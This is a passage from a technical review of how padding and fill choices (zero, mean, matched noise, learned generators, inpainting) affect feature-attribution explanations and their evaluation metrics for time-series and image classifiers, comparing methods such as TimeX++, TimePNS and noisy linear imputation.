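If padding left the distribution unchanged, all three averages would be the same and the result would be zero. Unlike KDE, MMD also compares the padded series with each other, so it can detect a fill that makes them too similar.

| Dataset | Measure | Zero | Mean | Matched noise | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | KDE (higher is better) | −36.7 | −36.5 | −53.9 | −28.8 |
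| | KL (lower is better) | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| | MMD (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | KDE | −90.1 | −83.0 | −100.0 | −57.9 |
| | KL | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| | MMD | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | KDE | −257.0 | −230.3 | −260.2 | −191.3 |
| | KL | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| | MMD | 0.248 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar | KDE | −432.0 | −429.3 | −474.5 | −426.4 |
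| | KL | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |
| | MMD | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

Noise has the worst KDE score on every dataset and the worst KL divergence on three. On MMD, it is far better than either constant on the first three datasets but slightly worse than the mean on LowVar. On FreqShapes, the KDE gap between noise and the mean is 17.3 on a logarithmic scale, so the estimated density around a typical noise-padded series is about 30 million times lower than around a mean-padded one. The ratio is this large because it compounds over 50 readings, and the factor per reading is only about 1.4.

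### Why the measures disagree

This explanation is inferred from the formulas and is not a finding of either paper. For one hidden reading with variance σ², the mean is, on average, a squared distance of σ² from a randomly chosen training value. An independent noise draw is 2σ² away, because both values vary. KDE depends only on how far a padded series is from the training series, so the mean scores better even though it has no spread.

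A small invented example shows the same split. Suppose two neighbouring Gaussian readings are hidden, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The table gives exact values for three fills. MMD uses a Gaussian similarity of width 1, and the log density is relative to its maximum.

| Fill | Average log density | KL divergence | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh real values | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
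| Mean | 0 | infinite | 0.30 |
| Matched noise | −5.3 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The mean gets a higher density than fresh real values do because it is at the peak of the distribution, while real readings are scattered around it. A high KDE score therefore does not prove that a fill looks real. The natural benchmark would be the score of real series that were not used to fit the estimate, which neither paper's comparison includes. Noise scores lower than both the mean and fresh real values because it breaks the correlation between neighbouring values, so its poor KDE results are not just an artefact of the measure.

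MMD also detects the broken correlation, but in this example it penalises the mean's lack of spread nearly six times as heavily. The penalty depends on the width of the similarity function, so a different width could change these numbers.

The KL results are harder to interpret. Zero and mean fill put exactly the same value in a hidden position every time, whereas real readings almost never repeat a value exactly, so the true divergence is infinite. Their finite KL values must therefore come from a smoothed or approximate estimate. KL also ranks the fills almost exactly as KDE does, so the two measures probably shouldn't count as independent evidence against noise.

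Liu and colleagues also plotted the series in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar points together. In the plots for FreqShapes, SeqComb-MV and a set of real heartbeat recordings, the padded series were separate from the originals. This suggests that the problem also occurs with real data, although distances between groups in such plots are unreliable.

### A constant can look like a signal

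In LowVar, the class depends on which of the two channels contains the low-variance stretch and on the average value of that stretch. Zero fill creates a stretch with no variation. Mean fill creates one with almost none, because with 5,000 training series, the means at neighbouring time steps should differ by only a few per cent of a reading's usual standard deviation. Either fill can therefore imitate the kind of pattern the classifier learned to detect.

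A sufficiency test makes this worse, because keeping only the real calm stretch and filling everything else with a constant makes both channels calm throughout. Whether the classifier confuses the fill with a real signal depends on how close the constant is to the average values that define the classes, and on how calm a real calm stretch is.

Matched noise should avoid most of this because its spread is close to that of the noisy background, but it scores worse than filling with the mean on all three measures for this dataset. The measures count every difference between series, including those the classifier ignores, so a fill can be closer to the training data and still be more misleading. An easy way to check this would be to hide the calm stretch with each fill and record which class the classifier predicts.

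### How TimeX++ corrects the padded series

TimeX++ trains two networks together while leaving the classifier unchanged. The first reads a series and gives each reading a probability of being kept, from which the method draws a mask of zeros and ones. The second, the generator, takes the mask and the complete original series and produces a new series x̃ for the classifier. The training loss is

L = L_LC + αL_M + β(L_KL + L_dr),

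where

- L_LC measures how much the classifier's output changes between the original and the new series;
- L_M pushes the probabilities towards a chosen level, usually 0.5, and discourages masks that switch on and off from one reading to the next;
- L_KL is the divergence between the distributions of new and real series;
- L_dr is the average squared difference between the new series and one padded with matched noise.

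The generator receives all the hidden values, so it could satisfy L_LC and L_KL perfectly by copying the original series. L_dr prevents this by pulling the hidden positions towards values that do not depend on the original.

This use of noise has a surprising consequence. The generator doesn't see the noise draw b, so it can't predict it. If m is the mask and μ and σ² are the training means and variances, the expected squared difference, summed over the features, is

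E‖x̃ − [mx + (1 − m)b]‖² = ‖x̃ − [mx + (1 − m)μ]‖² + Σ(1 − mᵢ)σᵢ².

The final sum does not depend on x̃, so on average L_dr pulls the generator's output towards a mean-filled series. The spread of the noise does not affect what the generator learns to produce, but it can affect the mask, because hiding a highly variable reading increases the loss.

This may explain why the generator has a worse MMD than noise on SeqComb-UV. Its MMD there is 0.078, compared with 0.009 for noise and 0.111 for the mean, as one would expect if its series vary too little. In every other comparison of fills, the generator has the best score. Its low KL divergence is the least impressive of these results, because the generator was trained to reduce a KL divergence.

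### Does the correction improve explanations?

Liu and colleagues compared the masks with the readings known to determine the class. They also used real heartbeat recordings (ECG), treating the QRS complex, the tall spike in each beat, as the correct readings. Precision is the share of marked readings that are correct, and recall is the share of correct readings that are marked. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

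| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |

TimeX, an earlier method by Queen and colleagues, trains a copy of the classifier on padded series instead of correcting the series. With a transformer classifier, TimeX++ did better than TimeX on all five datasets. With a convolutional network on FreqShapes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ scored 0.913, so the ranking depends partly on the classifier.

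To find out which parts of the method matter, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured AUPRC again.

| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Without L_dr, the tie to the padded series | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Without L_KL, the match to real data | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Without L_LC, the classifier's output | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
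| With soft masks | 0.779 | 0.727 | 0.615 |

Removing L_dr makes the explanations much worse. The AUPRC on ECG is then 0.152, which is probably little better than a random ranking, because the QRS complex takes up roughly an eighth of a normal heartbeat. Liu and colleagues say that the generator has no reference explanation without this term. Nothing else in the loss forces the generator to use the mask.

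The ablation removes the reference series altogether rather than replacing the noise with something else, so it doesn't show that matched noise is a good fill. Mean fill might work just as well, since the generator learns the same thing on average from a mean-filled reference as from a noise-padded one.

The L_KL term is meant to keep the new series realistic, and removing it worsens results by only 0.01 to 0.06. If unrealistic inputs were the main source of error in these explanations, we would expect a larger effect. But the other terms may already keep the series fairly close to real ones, so we can't tell from this test how much realism matters.

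Without L_LC, the method scores 0.621 on ECG, higher than any competing method. This is the strangest result, because L_LC is the only term in the loss that uses the classifier, so without it the method should have no information about the model it is supposed to explain. A plausible reason is that a mask can make padded series look more like real ones by keeping the readings furthest from the mean, which in a heartbeat are mostly in the QRS complex. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the classifier relies on. On the two synthetic datasets, removing L_LC lowers AUPRC to 0.225 and 0.095, so those tests do require information from the classifier.

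### Fixed and learned fills

Dynamask fills in a hidden reading by a fixed rule, using the readings just before or after it. On SeqComb-UV, its average precision over all thresholds was 0.878, but its average recall was only 0.103, so it marked few readings and most of them were correct. The fill may partly explain this. In a steadily rising stretch, the average of a reading's neighbours almost equals the reading itself, so Dynamask can "hide" much of the stretch without removing the trend.

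Extrmask, which Joseph Enguehard proposed in 2023, instead learns the fill with a network trained together with the mask, so the fill can adapt to the series. But a network with access to the whole series may put useful evidence back into the gap. To discourage this, Extrmask penalises replacement values that are far from zero. ContraLSP, a 2024 method by a team that included Zichuan Liu, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network on examples that should be similar and examples that should differ. It steers the fill towards series of a different kind from the one being explained, so that the hidden part no longer supports the original prediction.

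WinIT also uses a generative model to fill hidden readings, but it did worse than Dynamask on SeqComb-MV and ECG. A learned fill evidently doesn't guarantee a better explanation. The methods differ in how they search for masks and calculate scores, so the AUPRC table can't show how much any fill contributed.

Learned networks are faster once trained. TimeX++ explains a series with a single pass through its mask network, while Dynamask runs a new search for each series. On the test data of Boiler, a collection of machine-fault recordings, TimeX++ took 0.9 seconds and Dynamask took about 3,780.

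Oublal and colleagues avoid filling individual readings. Their method, TimeSAE, encodes a series as a small number of active "concepts", and a decoder turns these back into a series. To remove something, they switch off a concept and decode again, so every reading can change in a coordinated way. They used the same three measures of closeness to compare TimeSAE with TimeX++ on hourly data from electricity transformers:

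| Test data | Method | KDE | KL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | TimeX++ | −44.1 | 0.196 | 0.018 |
| | TimeSAE | −43.6 | 0.182 | 0.016 |
| A different region | TimeX++ | −48.7 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| | TimeSAE | −47.2 | 0.245 | 0.089 |

TimeSAE's series are slightly closer to the real data in both cases, but the change of region matters far more than the choice of method, since it raises MMD more than fivefold for both methods. A fill learned from one dataset can become unrealistic when the data change, and so can the means and variances used for matched noise.

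### Changing only the fill

In one test, Liu and colleagues kept each explanation fixed and changed only the fill. They replaced the 10 per cent of readings that the explanation ranked highest with either an average value of the feature or zero. They then measured the classifier's AUROC, which is 1 when the classifier separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. A lower value counts as better, as in other deletion tests. The table shows three of the five datasets: Epilepsy (brain recordings), Boiler and PAM (movement sensors).

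| Ranking | Epilepsy, mean | Epilepsy, zero | Boiler, mean | Boiler, zero | PAM, mean | PAM, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.895 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 | 0.808 | 0.555 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 | 0.563 | 0.416 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 | 0.355 | 0.385 | 0.361 | 0.717 | 0.775 |

Filling masked readings with zero instead of the mean lowers the AUROC for TimeX++ on Epilepsy from 0.845 to 0.355. The same readings are hidden in both cases, and neither constant reveals much about them, so almost all of the difference must come from the fill. The choice of fill also changes which method looks best. On Epilepsy, Dynamask leads with the mean, while TimeX++ leads narrowly with zeros. On PAM, TimeX++ leads with the mean and TimeX leads with zeros.

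An AUROC below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to rank the classes in the wrong order. Losing information would normally move the AUROC towards 0.5, so the zeros may be acting as evidence for the wrong class. But the explanations were built to find the evidence for each original prediction, so hiding that evidence can also leave mostly readings that support another class.

Liu and colleagues suggest that zeros may suit these classifiers better because they produce larger drops. The drops could equally be larger because the zeros themselves distort the classifier's output. Liu and colleagues did not test matched noise here, although it would be a natural third fill to try with the same masks.

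Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that classifiers can tolerate noise. They extended TimeX++ to produce counterfactuals, which are series altered so that the classifier assigns them to a different, chosen class. Their method changes only the readings inside the mask and keeps the rest at their real values, so it needs no fill. On the Epilepsy dataset, it reached the chosen class 95 per cent of the time while altering 14 per cent of the readings. They also added standard Gaussian noise at random time steps. Even with noise at half of the steps, the counterfactuals for the FreqShapes and LowVar datasets still reached the chosen class more than 80 per cent of the time.

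This doesn't mean that noise padding is equally harmless. The classifier was very confident about these counterfactuals to begin with. It was less confident about a competing method's counterfactuals, and they lost their class much sooner.

### Noise for sufficiency, a latent space for necessity

New methods still use matched noise. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define both sufficiency and necessity. Noise replaces the unmarked readings in the definition of sufficiency and the marked readings in the definition of necessity. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the marked readings changes the prediction, given that replacing the unmarked ones preserves it.

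Their method, TimePNS, only partly follows these definitions. In the first stage, it trains a mask for sufficiency by sending noise-padded series to the unchanged classifier without a generator to correct them. For necessity, Ma and colleagues argue that directly changing observed readings disturbs several underlying factors at once and produces unrealistic series. They therefore encode the series as a sequence of latent (hidden) factors and change one factor at a single time step. A learned model of how the factors influence each other propagates the change to later time steps, and a decoder turns the result back into a series. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence, and a second round of training uses these scores to refine the mask.

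The fill needs more care when testing necessity. If strange noise makes the classifier change its answer, a sufficiency test will wrongly reject some good masks, while a necessity test will make unimportant readings look essential. In the latent approach, the decoder may also produce unrealistic series, and the learned influences between factors may be wrong.

One Epilepsy recording shows why it is useful to test necessity separately. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the time steps, and each selection alone preserved the prediction. Removing the selected steps lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The steps TimeX selected were therefore sufficient but almost entirely redundant.

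In a broader comparison, Ma and colleagues took readings that one method ranked in its top 25 per cent and another did not, and replaced them with samples from a Gaussian distribution estimated from the training data. In most cases, replacing the readings chosen only by TimePNS changed the prediction more than replacing those chosen only by TimeX or TimeX++. But this test uses the kind of noise that TimePNS avoids when calculating necessity, so part of the effect may come from the replacement values.

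Ma and colleagues report a higher AUPRC for TimePNS than for TimeX++ on all three synthetic datasets they used. But their figures for TimeX++ are lower than those Liu and colleagues published, while their figures for the other competitors are the same.

| Dataset | TimePNS | TimeX++, according to Ma and colleagues | TimeX++, according to Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.891 |
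| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.666 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.947 |

TimePNS would be behind on all three when compared with the published figures. The two teams may have trained different classifiers or used different settings, so it is unclear whether the more elaborate treatment of necessity makes the masks more accurate.

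## Does noise erase information from images without making them out-of-distribution?

An ideal fill would hide everything in the covered region of a photograph while keeping the image in-distribution for the classifier. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 11 fills, including two kinds of random noise, and found that none did both. They generated more than 20,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and scored them with the deletion and insertion metrics.

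### Eleven fills

| Kind of fill | Versions |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, a random colour, the dataset's average colour, its median colour, the picture's own average colour |
| Random noise | Uniform between 0 and 1, or Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Shuffled pixels | Taken from the whole picture, or from nearby |
| Altered frequencies | Scrambled strengths of the picture's waves, or scrambled positions |

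Whether this Gaussian noise counts as matched noise depends on the scale of the pixel values. ImageNet's pixels have roughly these statistics on three common scales:

| Pixel scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian draws outside the valid range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 66% |
| −1 to 1 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 32% |
| Standardised | 0 | 1 | 3% |

The Gaussian noise is close to matched noise only if the pixels are standardised. Picard and colleagues do not give the pixel scale, but they probably did not standardise, because they list zero and the dataset's average colour as separate fills, and these would be the same colour in standardised pixels. Their Gaussian noise was therefore probably too strong. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the uniform noise was the better match, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

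### Removing more makes pictures stranger

Picard and colleagues give each padded image an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is the distance between its activations in a late layer of the network and those of the nearest training image. They measure how much information a fill removes by how much it lowers the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities. Among the ordinary fills, those that lowered the logits more also moved the images further from the training data.

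Part of this trade-off may come from how removal is measured. Zero, the dataset's average colour and both kinds of noise all erase the hidden pixel values completely. A classifier that had properly learned to answer from the visible features would therefore give the same score v\*(S) for all of them. If the logits fall further with Gaussian noise than with the average colour, the extra fall must come from the network's response to the noise, not from lost information. Kang and colleagues describe a drift towards a constant output, which could have this effect on out-of-distribution images.

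The trade-off between erasing information and keeping images in-distribution is more convincing for fills that keep some information. For example, shuffling nearby pixels preserves a region's colours, which helps the image look normal but may also help the network recognise what was there. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares zero fill with random noise in deletion tests, and attributes the drop in the classifier's output to both lost information and the isolation of the remaining pixels.

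Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, interpret almost the same quantity in the opposite way. They hide random patches, track the probability of the original class, and call a fill more reliable if that probability stays high. But the probability can stay high either because the network handles the fill well or because the fill reveals what it covers. An estimate of v\*(S), such as the score of a classifier retrained on padded images, would help distinguish these cases.

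Blücher and colleagues tested five fills, none of them noise. Patches from random training pictures did badly, even though they came from real photographs, because their content did not fit the rest of the picture. The choice of fill affected the retained probability more than the other factors they varied, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches.

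In some cases, the effect of a fill still depended on the network. A standard ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly when patches were filled with the dataset's average colour. Another ResNet-50, trained on much more heavily altered images, still confidently recognised the original class in heavily covered images. A fill that is out-of-distribution for one network can therefore be harmless for another with the same architecture.

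Picard and colleagues also gave ResNet-50 images made entirely of fill. An image with no information should produce nearly equal logits for all classes, since ImageNet's classes are about equally common. For most of the eight fills tested, however, the network confidently predicted particular classes. This affects both insertion tests, which start from such an image, and deletion tests, which end with one. For example, if a network classifies noise as a jigsaw puzzle, a deletion test on a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle may never lower the score.

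Qiu and colleagues keep the ordinary fills but give less weight to strange pictures. They calculate h, the highest cosine similarity between the padded picture's late activations and the network's weights for any class, and turn it into an inlier score:

s = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here h_original comes from the complete picture and h_grey from one that is entirely grey. The method multiplies the class score by s before it builds the attribution. Suppose h is 0.8 for the original, 0.3 for the grey picture and 0.5 for a padded one (invented numbers). Then s is 0.4, and a class score of 0.9 counts as only 0.36.

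This reduces the influence of confident predictions on unfamiliar images, but it can also penalise ordinary loss of information, since hiding the object lowers h even if the fill looks natural. Conversely, h may stay high for an unfamiliar image if its pattern of grey patches strongly resembles a maze.

### Different fills favour different explanations

Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. With ResNet-50, the ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill that suited it. Deletion was equally unreliable with the vision transformer.

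The problem arises even in a linear model, which Picard and colleagues analyse. Its output is a weighted sum of the features (plus a constant). With zero fill, hiding feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the deletion score is lowest when the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ are hidden first. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all rank the features in this order if their baseline is also zero. If the tester instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to feature i, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, so the best order depends only on the weights.

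In the invented model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.9, feature 1 contributes 1.2 to the output and feature 2 contributes 0.9, for a total of 2.1. The deletion score is the sum of the average outputs after each of the two deletion steps, and lower is better.

| What happens to a hidden feature | Feature 1 first | Feature 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero replaces it | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | Feature 1 first |
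| The tester adds uniform noise to it | 3.6 + 4.1 = 7.7 | 2.6 + 4.1 = 6.7 | Feature 2 first |
| Uniform noise replaces it | 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4 | 1.7 + 2.0 = 3.7 | Feature 2 first |

Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency and SmoothGrad are the best methods for added noise. Saliency ranks features by the gradient of the output, and SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the input. In a linear model, both rank the feature with the largest weight first, so they would hide feature 1 first and get 7.7, the worse score.

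The proof seems to contain a sign error. Noise with a positive mean raises the output when the weight is positive, so the feature with the smallest weight should go first. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on different quantities under the two fills. With zero-mean noise, every order would get the same score on average.

The experiments by Picard and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, as padding with matched noise does, instead of adding noise to them. Replacing feature i in a linear model lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) on average, where μᵢ is the mean of the noise. In the example, that is −0.3 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2, so feature 2 should go first. Mean fill gives the same order, because a linear model's average output for noise equals its output for the mean of the noise. In a deep network, where the two can differ, it is much harder to predict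 which explanations a given fill will favour.

Explanations also tend to score better when the test uses the same fill as they do. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, with several fills. They tested them with a classical inpainting program, which filled patches from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values that used this program scored 0.47 and those that used the average colour scored 0.40, on a scale where a random ranking gets zero. The best method outside the Shapley family scored 0.35, below even the Shapley values that used the average colour.

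### Most of the insertion score comes from strange pictures

With ResNet-50, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings. With the vision transformer, they were only slightly more stable and depended much more on the fill than with ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues identified the steps that supplied 80 per cent of each score and checked how far the pictures at those steps were from the training data. The pictures were mostly strongly OOD for insertion, whereas most of the deletion score came from a few steps close to the original picture. The researchers therefore do not take insertion's greater stability as evidence that it is more trustworthy. The 80 per cent is a cut-off in the analysis, not a precise measure of how much of the score is unreliable.

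The difference follows largely from the shapes of the two curves. Suppose a network's score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the tester hides the most important 20 per cent of the pixels in the deletion test, and rises from 0 to 1 as the tester reveals the same pixels in the insertion test, then stays at 1. The area under the deletion curve is 0.1, and 80 per cent of it accumulates before 12 per cent of the picture is hidden. The area under the insertion curve is 0.9, and 44 per cent of it comes from pictures in which fill still covers more than half the pixels.

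Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion is stable because it starts from an out-of-distribution image whatever the fill, and rewards the methods that bring the image back to normal in the fewest steps. This may be partly appropriate, since the pixels that restore a normal response can also be the ones behind the original prediction. But the score would also reflect how the network handles out-of-distribution images, which is a separate question from which pixels led to that prediction.

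Explanation methods have the same problem. Occluding a small square leaves most of the photograph unchanged, but a search for a small sufficient region compares images that are mostly fill, so the quality of the fill matters more for the search.

### Can a combined score make rankings consistent?

Blücher and colleagues propose combining two deletion tests. Let D be the area under the output curve when the most important patches go first, L the area when the least important go first, and R the area for a random order. A good explanation has a small D and a large L. Its improvement over a random order is R − D in one test and L − R in the other, and the sum of the two,

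(R − D) + (L − R) = L − D,

is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). If both tests use the same fill, L is simply the insertion score, because hiding the least important patches first produces the same pictures as insertion in reverse order.

R, the area for a random order, varies greatly between fills. If a harsh fill gives an R of only 0.1, even a perfect explanation can improve on it by at most 0.1 when the most important patches are removed first, but by up to 0.9 when the least important are removed first. A gentle fill reverses these limits. R cancels out of SRG, so the highest possible SRG is always 1.

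To test this, Blücher and colleagues ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures, using 40 versions of the test that combined five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. Hiding the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and hiding the least important first produced 23. SRG reduced the number to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For one method, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the improvements in the separate tests.

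Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten fills and 12 attribution methods. SRG rankings still depended on the fill about as much as deletion and insertion rankings did. They think the earlier result was more stable because Blücher and colleagues had not included any fills that remove a lot of information. The scores could also explain the difference, since Blücher and colleagues used probabilities, while Picard and colleagues used logits, which have no upper limit. Another possible reason is the number of methods. Twelve methods can be ordered in 479 million ways and six in only 720, so exact agreement is much less likely with twelve. A measure of how similar the rankings were would make the two studies easier to compare.

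The two-feature model shows that SRG can't solve the problem completely. With zero fill, an explanation that ranks feature 1 above feature 2 has an SRG of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, which is better than a random order. With uniform noise, its SRG is 3.7 − 4.4 = −0.7, which is worse than a random order. Subtracting one test from the other removes the effect of the fill's overall harshness, but a fill can still change which feature appears more important.

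*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the freedom to choose such settings as something an attacker can exploit, and shows that seemingly harmless changes can greatly alter the scores of explanation methods. It recommends ranking the methods across many settings, which makes it harder to pick a fill that gives a desired result, although an average over several misleading fills can still be misleading.

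### A blank picture for each network

Because a fill that looks empty to people can still be evidence to a network, Picard and colleagues create a separate fill for each network, designed to look empty to that network. They describe a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). They fix the strengths r at the average for the dataset and search for the phases φ that minimise

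‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture and f_ℓ is the network up to the input of its last layer. If the search reaches zero, the last layer receives no signal and returns only its built-in constants.

Like matched noise, this fill does not depend on the picture being explained, but it has the usual balance of coarse and fine detail, so it is not speckled. It achieved a better trade-off than the other fills between removing information and keeping pictures in-distribution. The resulting pictures looked very different across nine ImageNet networks, which supports the idea that a picture can be uninformative for one network but informative for another.

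The good result is partly to be expected, however, because the search shrinks the activations that produce the logits, and Picard and colleagues measure removal by the fall in the logits. When the activations are all zero, the OOD score is the distance from zero to the activations of the nearest training picture, which is small only if some training picture also has weak activations. The search also uses a picture made entirely of fill, so it does not control what happens at the border between the fill and a photograph.

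Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss the best solution. They also expect the trade-off to remain for any fill that ignores the rest of the picture. They do not yet trust inpainting, which does use the rest of the picture, because it can put back the snow that led a classifier to recognise a husky.

### The outline of a mask can reveal the class

Even if a fill hides every covered value, the shape of the covered region can still show what was there. In a task where the classifier must say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a good explanation marks the object. If a tester paints the marked pixels grey, the object disappears, but the position of the grey region still shows which side it was on. A classifier newly trained on the painted pictures could learn to use that position, and the explanation would look bad because hiding the pixels it marked as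 most important did not reduce accuracy.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the padded picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The term on the left is the information about the class that the padded picture contains, and it limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. I(C; x′ | M) is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask itself, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds once the padded picture is known. If the fill makes the mask's outline obvious, this last term is zero, and the term on the left includes all of I(C; M).

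To find out how much a mask can reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone. The masks came from attributions for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for one trained on the complete pictures. They also trained a small network to find pixels filled with the average colour, and it made almost no mistakes.

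Their alternative, a simple conditional fill called noisy linear imputation, sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and the diagonal ones 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the fill is 2.0/6 + 2.0/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the method solves their equations together. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to prevent a network from detecting the exact averages.

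This fill made it much harder to tell which pixels were original and reduced the effect of out-of-distribution inputs on the classifier. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Rong and colleagues hid the 10 per cent of pixels that one explanation method ranked highest.

| Fill | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 44.1% | 74.9% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 67.7% | 69.7% |

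Retraining raised accuracy by 31 percentage points when the masked pixels were filled with the average colour, but by only two with noisy linear imputation. The larger gain suggests that most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy with the average colour came from the unfamiliar fill. The retrained classifier was more accurate with the average colour than with noisy linear imputation, probably because the average colour left the outlines of the masked areas visible.

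Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods and checked whether the rankings agreed when they changed the order of removal or retrained the classifier. They measured agreement by correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Food-101 contains larger photographs of food.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, linear | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, linear |
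|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most or least important first, original | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained or original, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained or original, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Retrained and original classifiers agree closely on both datasets, so testers can skip retraining. Skipping it cut the time for one explanation method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The evidence on removal order is weaker, because on Food-101 the new fill made the two orders agree less when the classifier was not retrained. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' scores were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking.

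They did not test independent noise, but it probably does not hide the outline well. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, almost the same as the readings in the earlier sensor example, so the difference between an original pixel and a noise pixel next to it has about nine times the variance of the difference between two original neighbours. If the values were Gaussian and half of the pixels were filled, a detector that compared each pixel with just one original neighbour would be right about 74 per cent of the time. A network that uses a whole patch of pixels should do much better.

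Even if a classifier was never retrained on masked images, a mask's outline may give away the class by resembling the object it covers. When Blücher and colleagues divided images along object boundaries instead of into squares, the standard ResNet-50 kept more of its confidence in the original class with all three of their simplest fills. They mention leakage through the outline as a possible reason.

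The risk that a mask's shape reveals the class is greater when a method trains the mask and the classifier together. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) fills hidden pixels with Gaussian noise that has the image's own mean and standard deviation, to limit the shift away from real images. One network produces the mask after seeing the whole image, and another classifies the masked image. Because training rewards both networks for the correct class, the first could learn to encode the class in the shape of the mask. The method encourages small, smooth masks, which limits how much they can encode but does not rule it out. Training a separate classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information about the class the masks contain.

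## Should the fill depend on the features left visible?

Matched noise comes from the same distribution whatever the rest of the input looks like. A conditional fill has to agree with the features left visible, so in a photograph of a beach at dusk it should look like dim sand. Noisy linear imputation works this way, and the TimeX++ generator does so more loosely. This agreement makes a padded input more realistic but also lets the visible features determine what appears in the gap. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting explanation still describes the classifier.

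Let S be the set of visible features, x_S their values and X_H a random draw of the hidden ones. With an independent fill, the score for S is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)],

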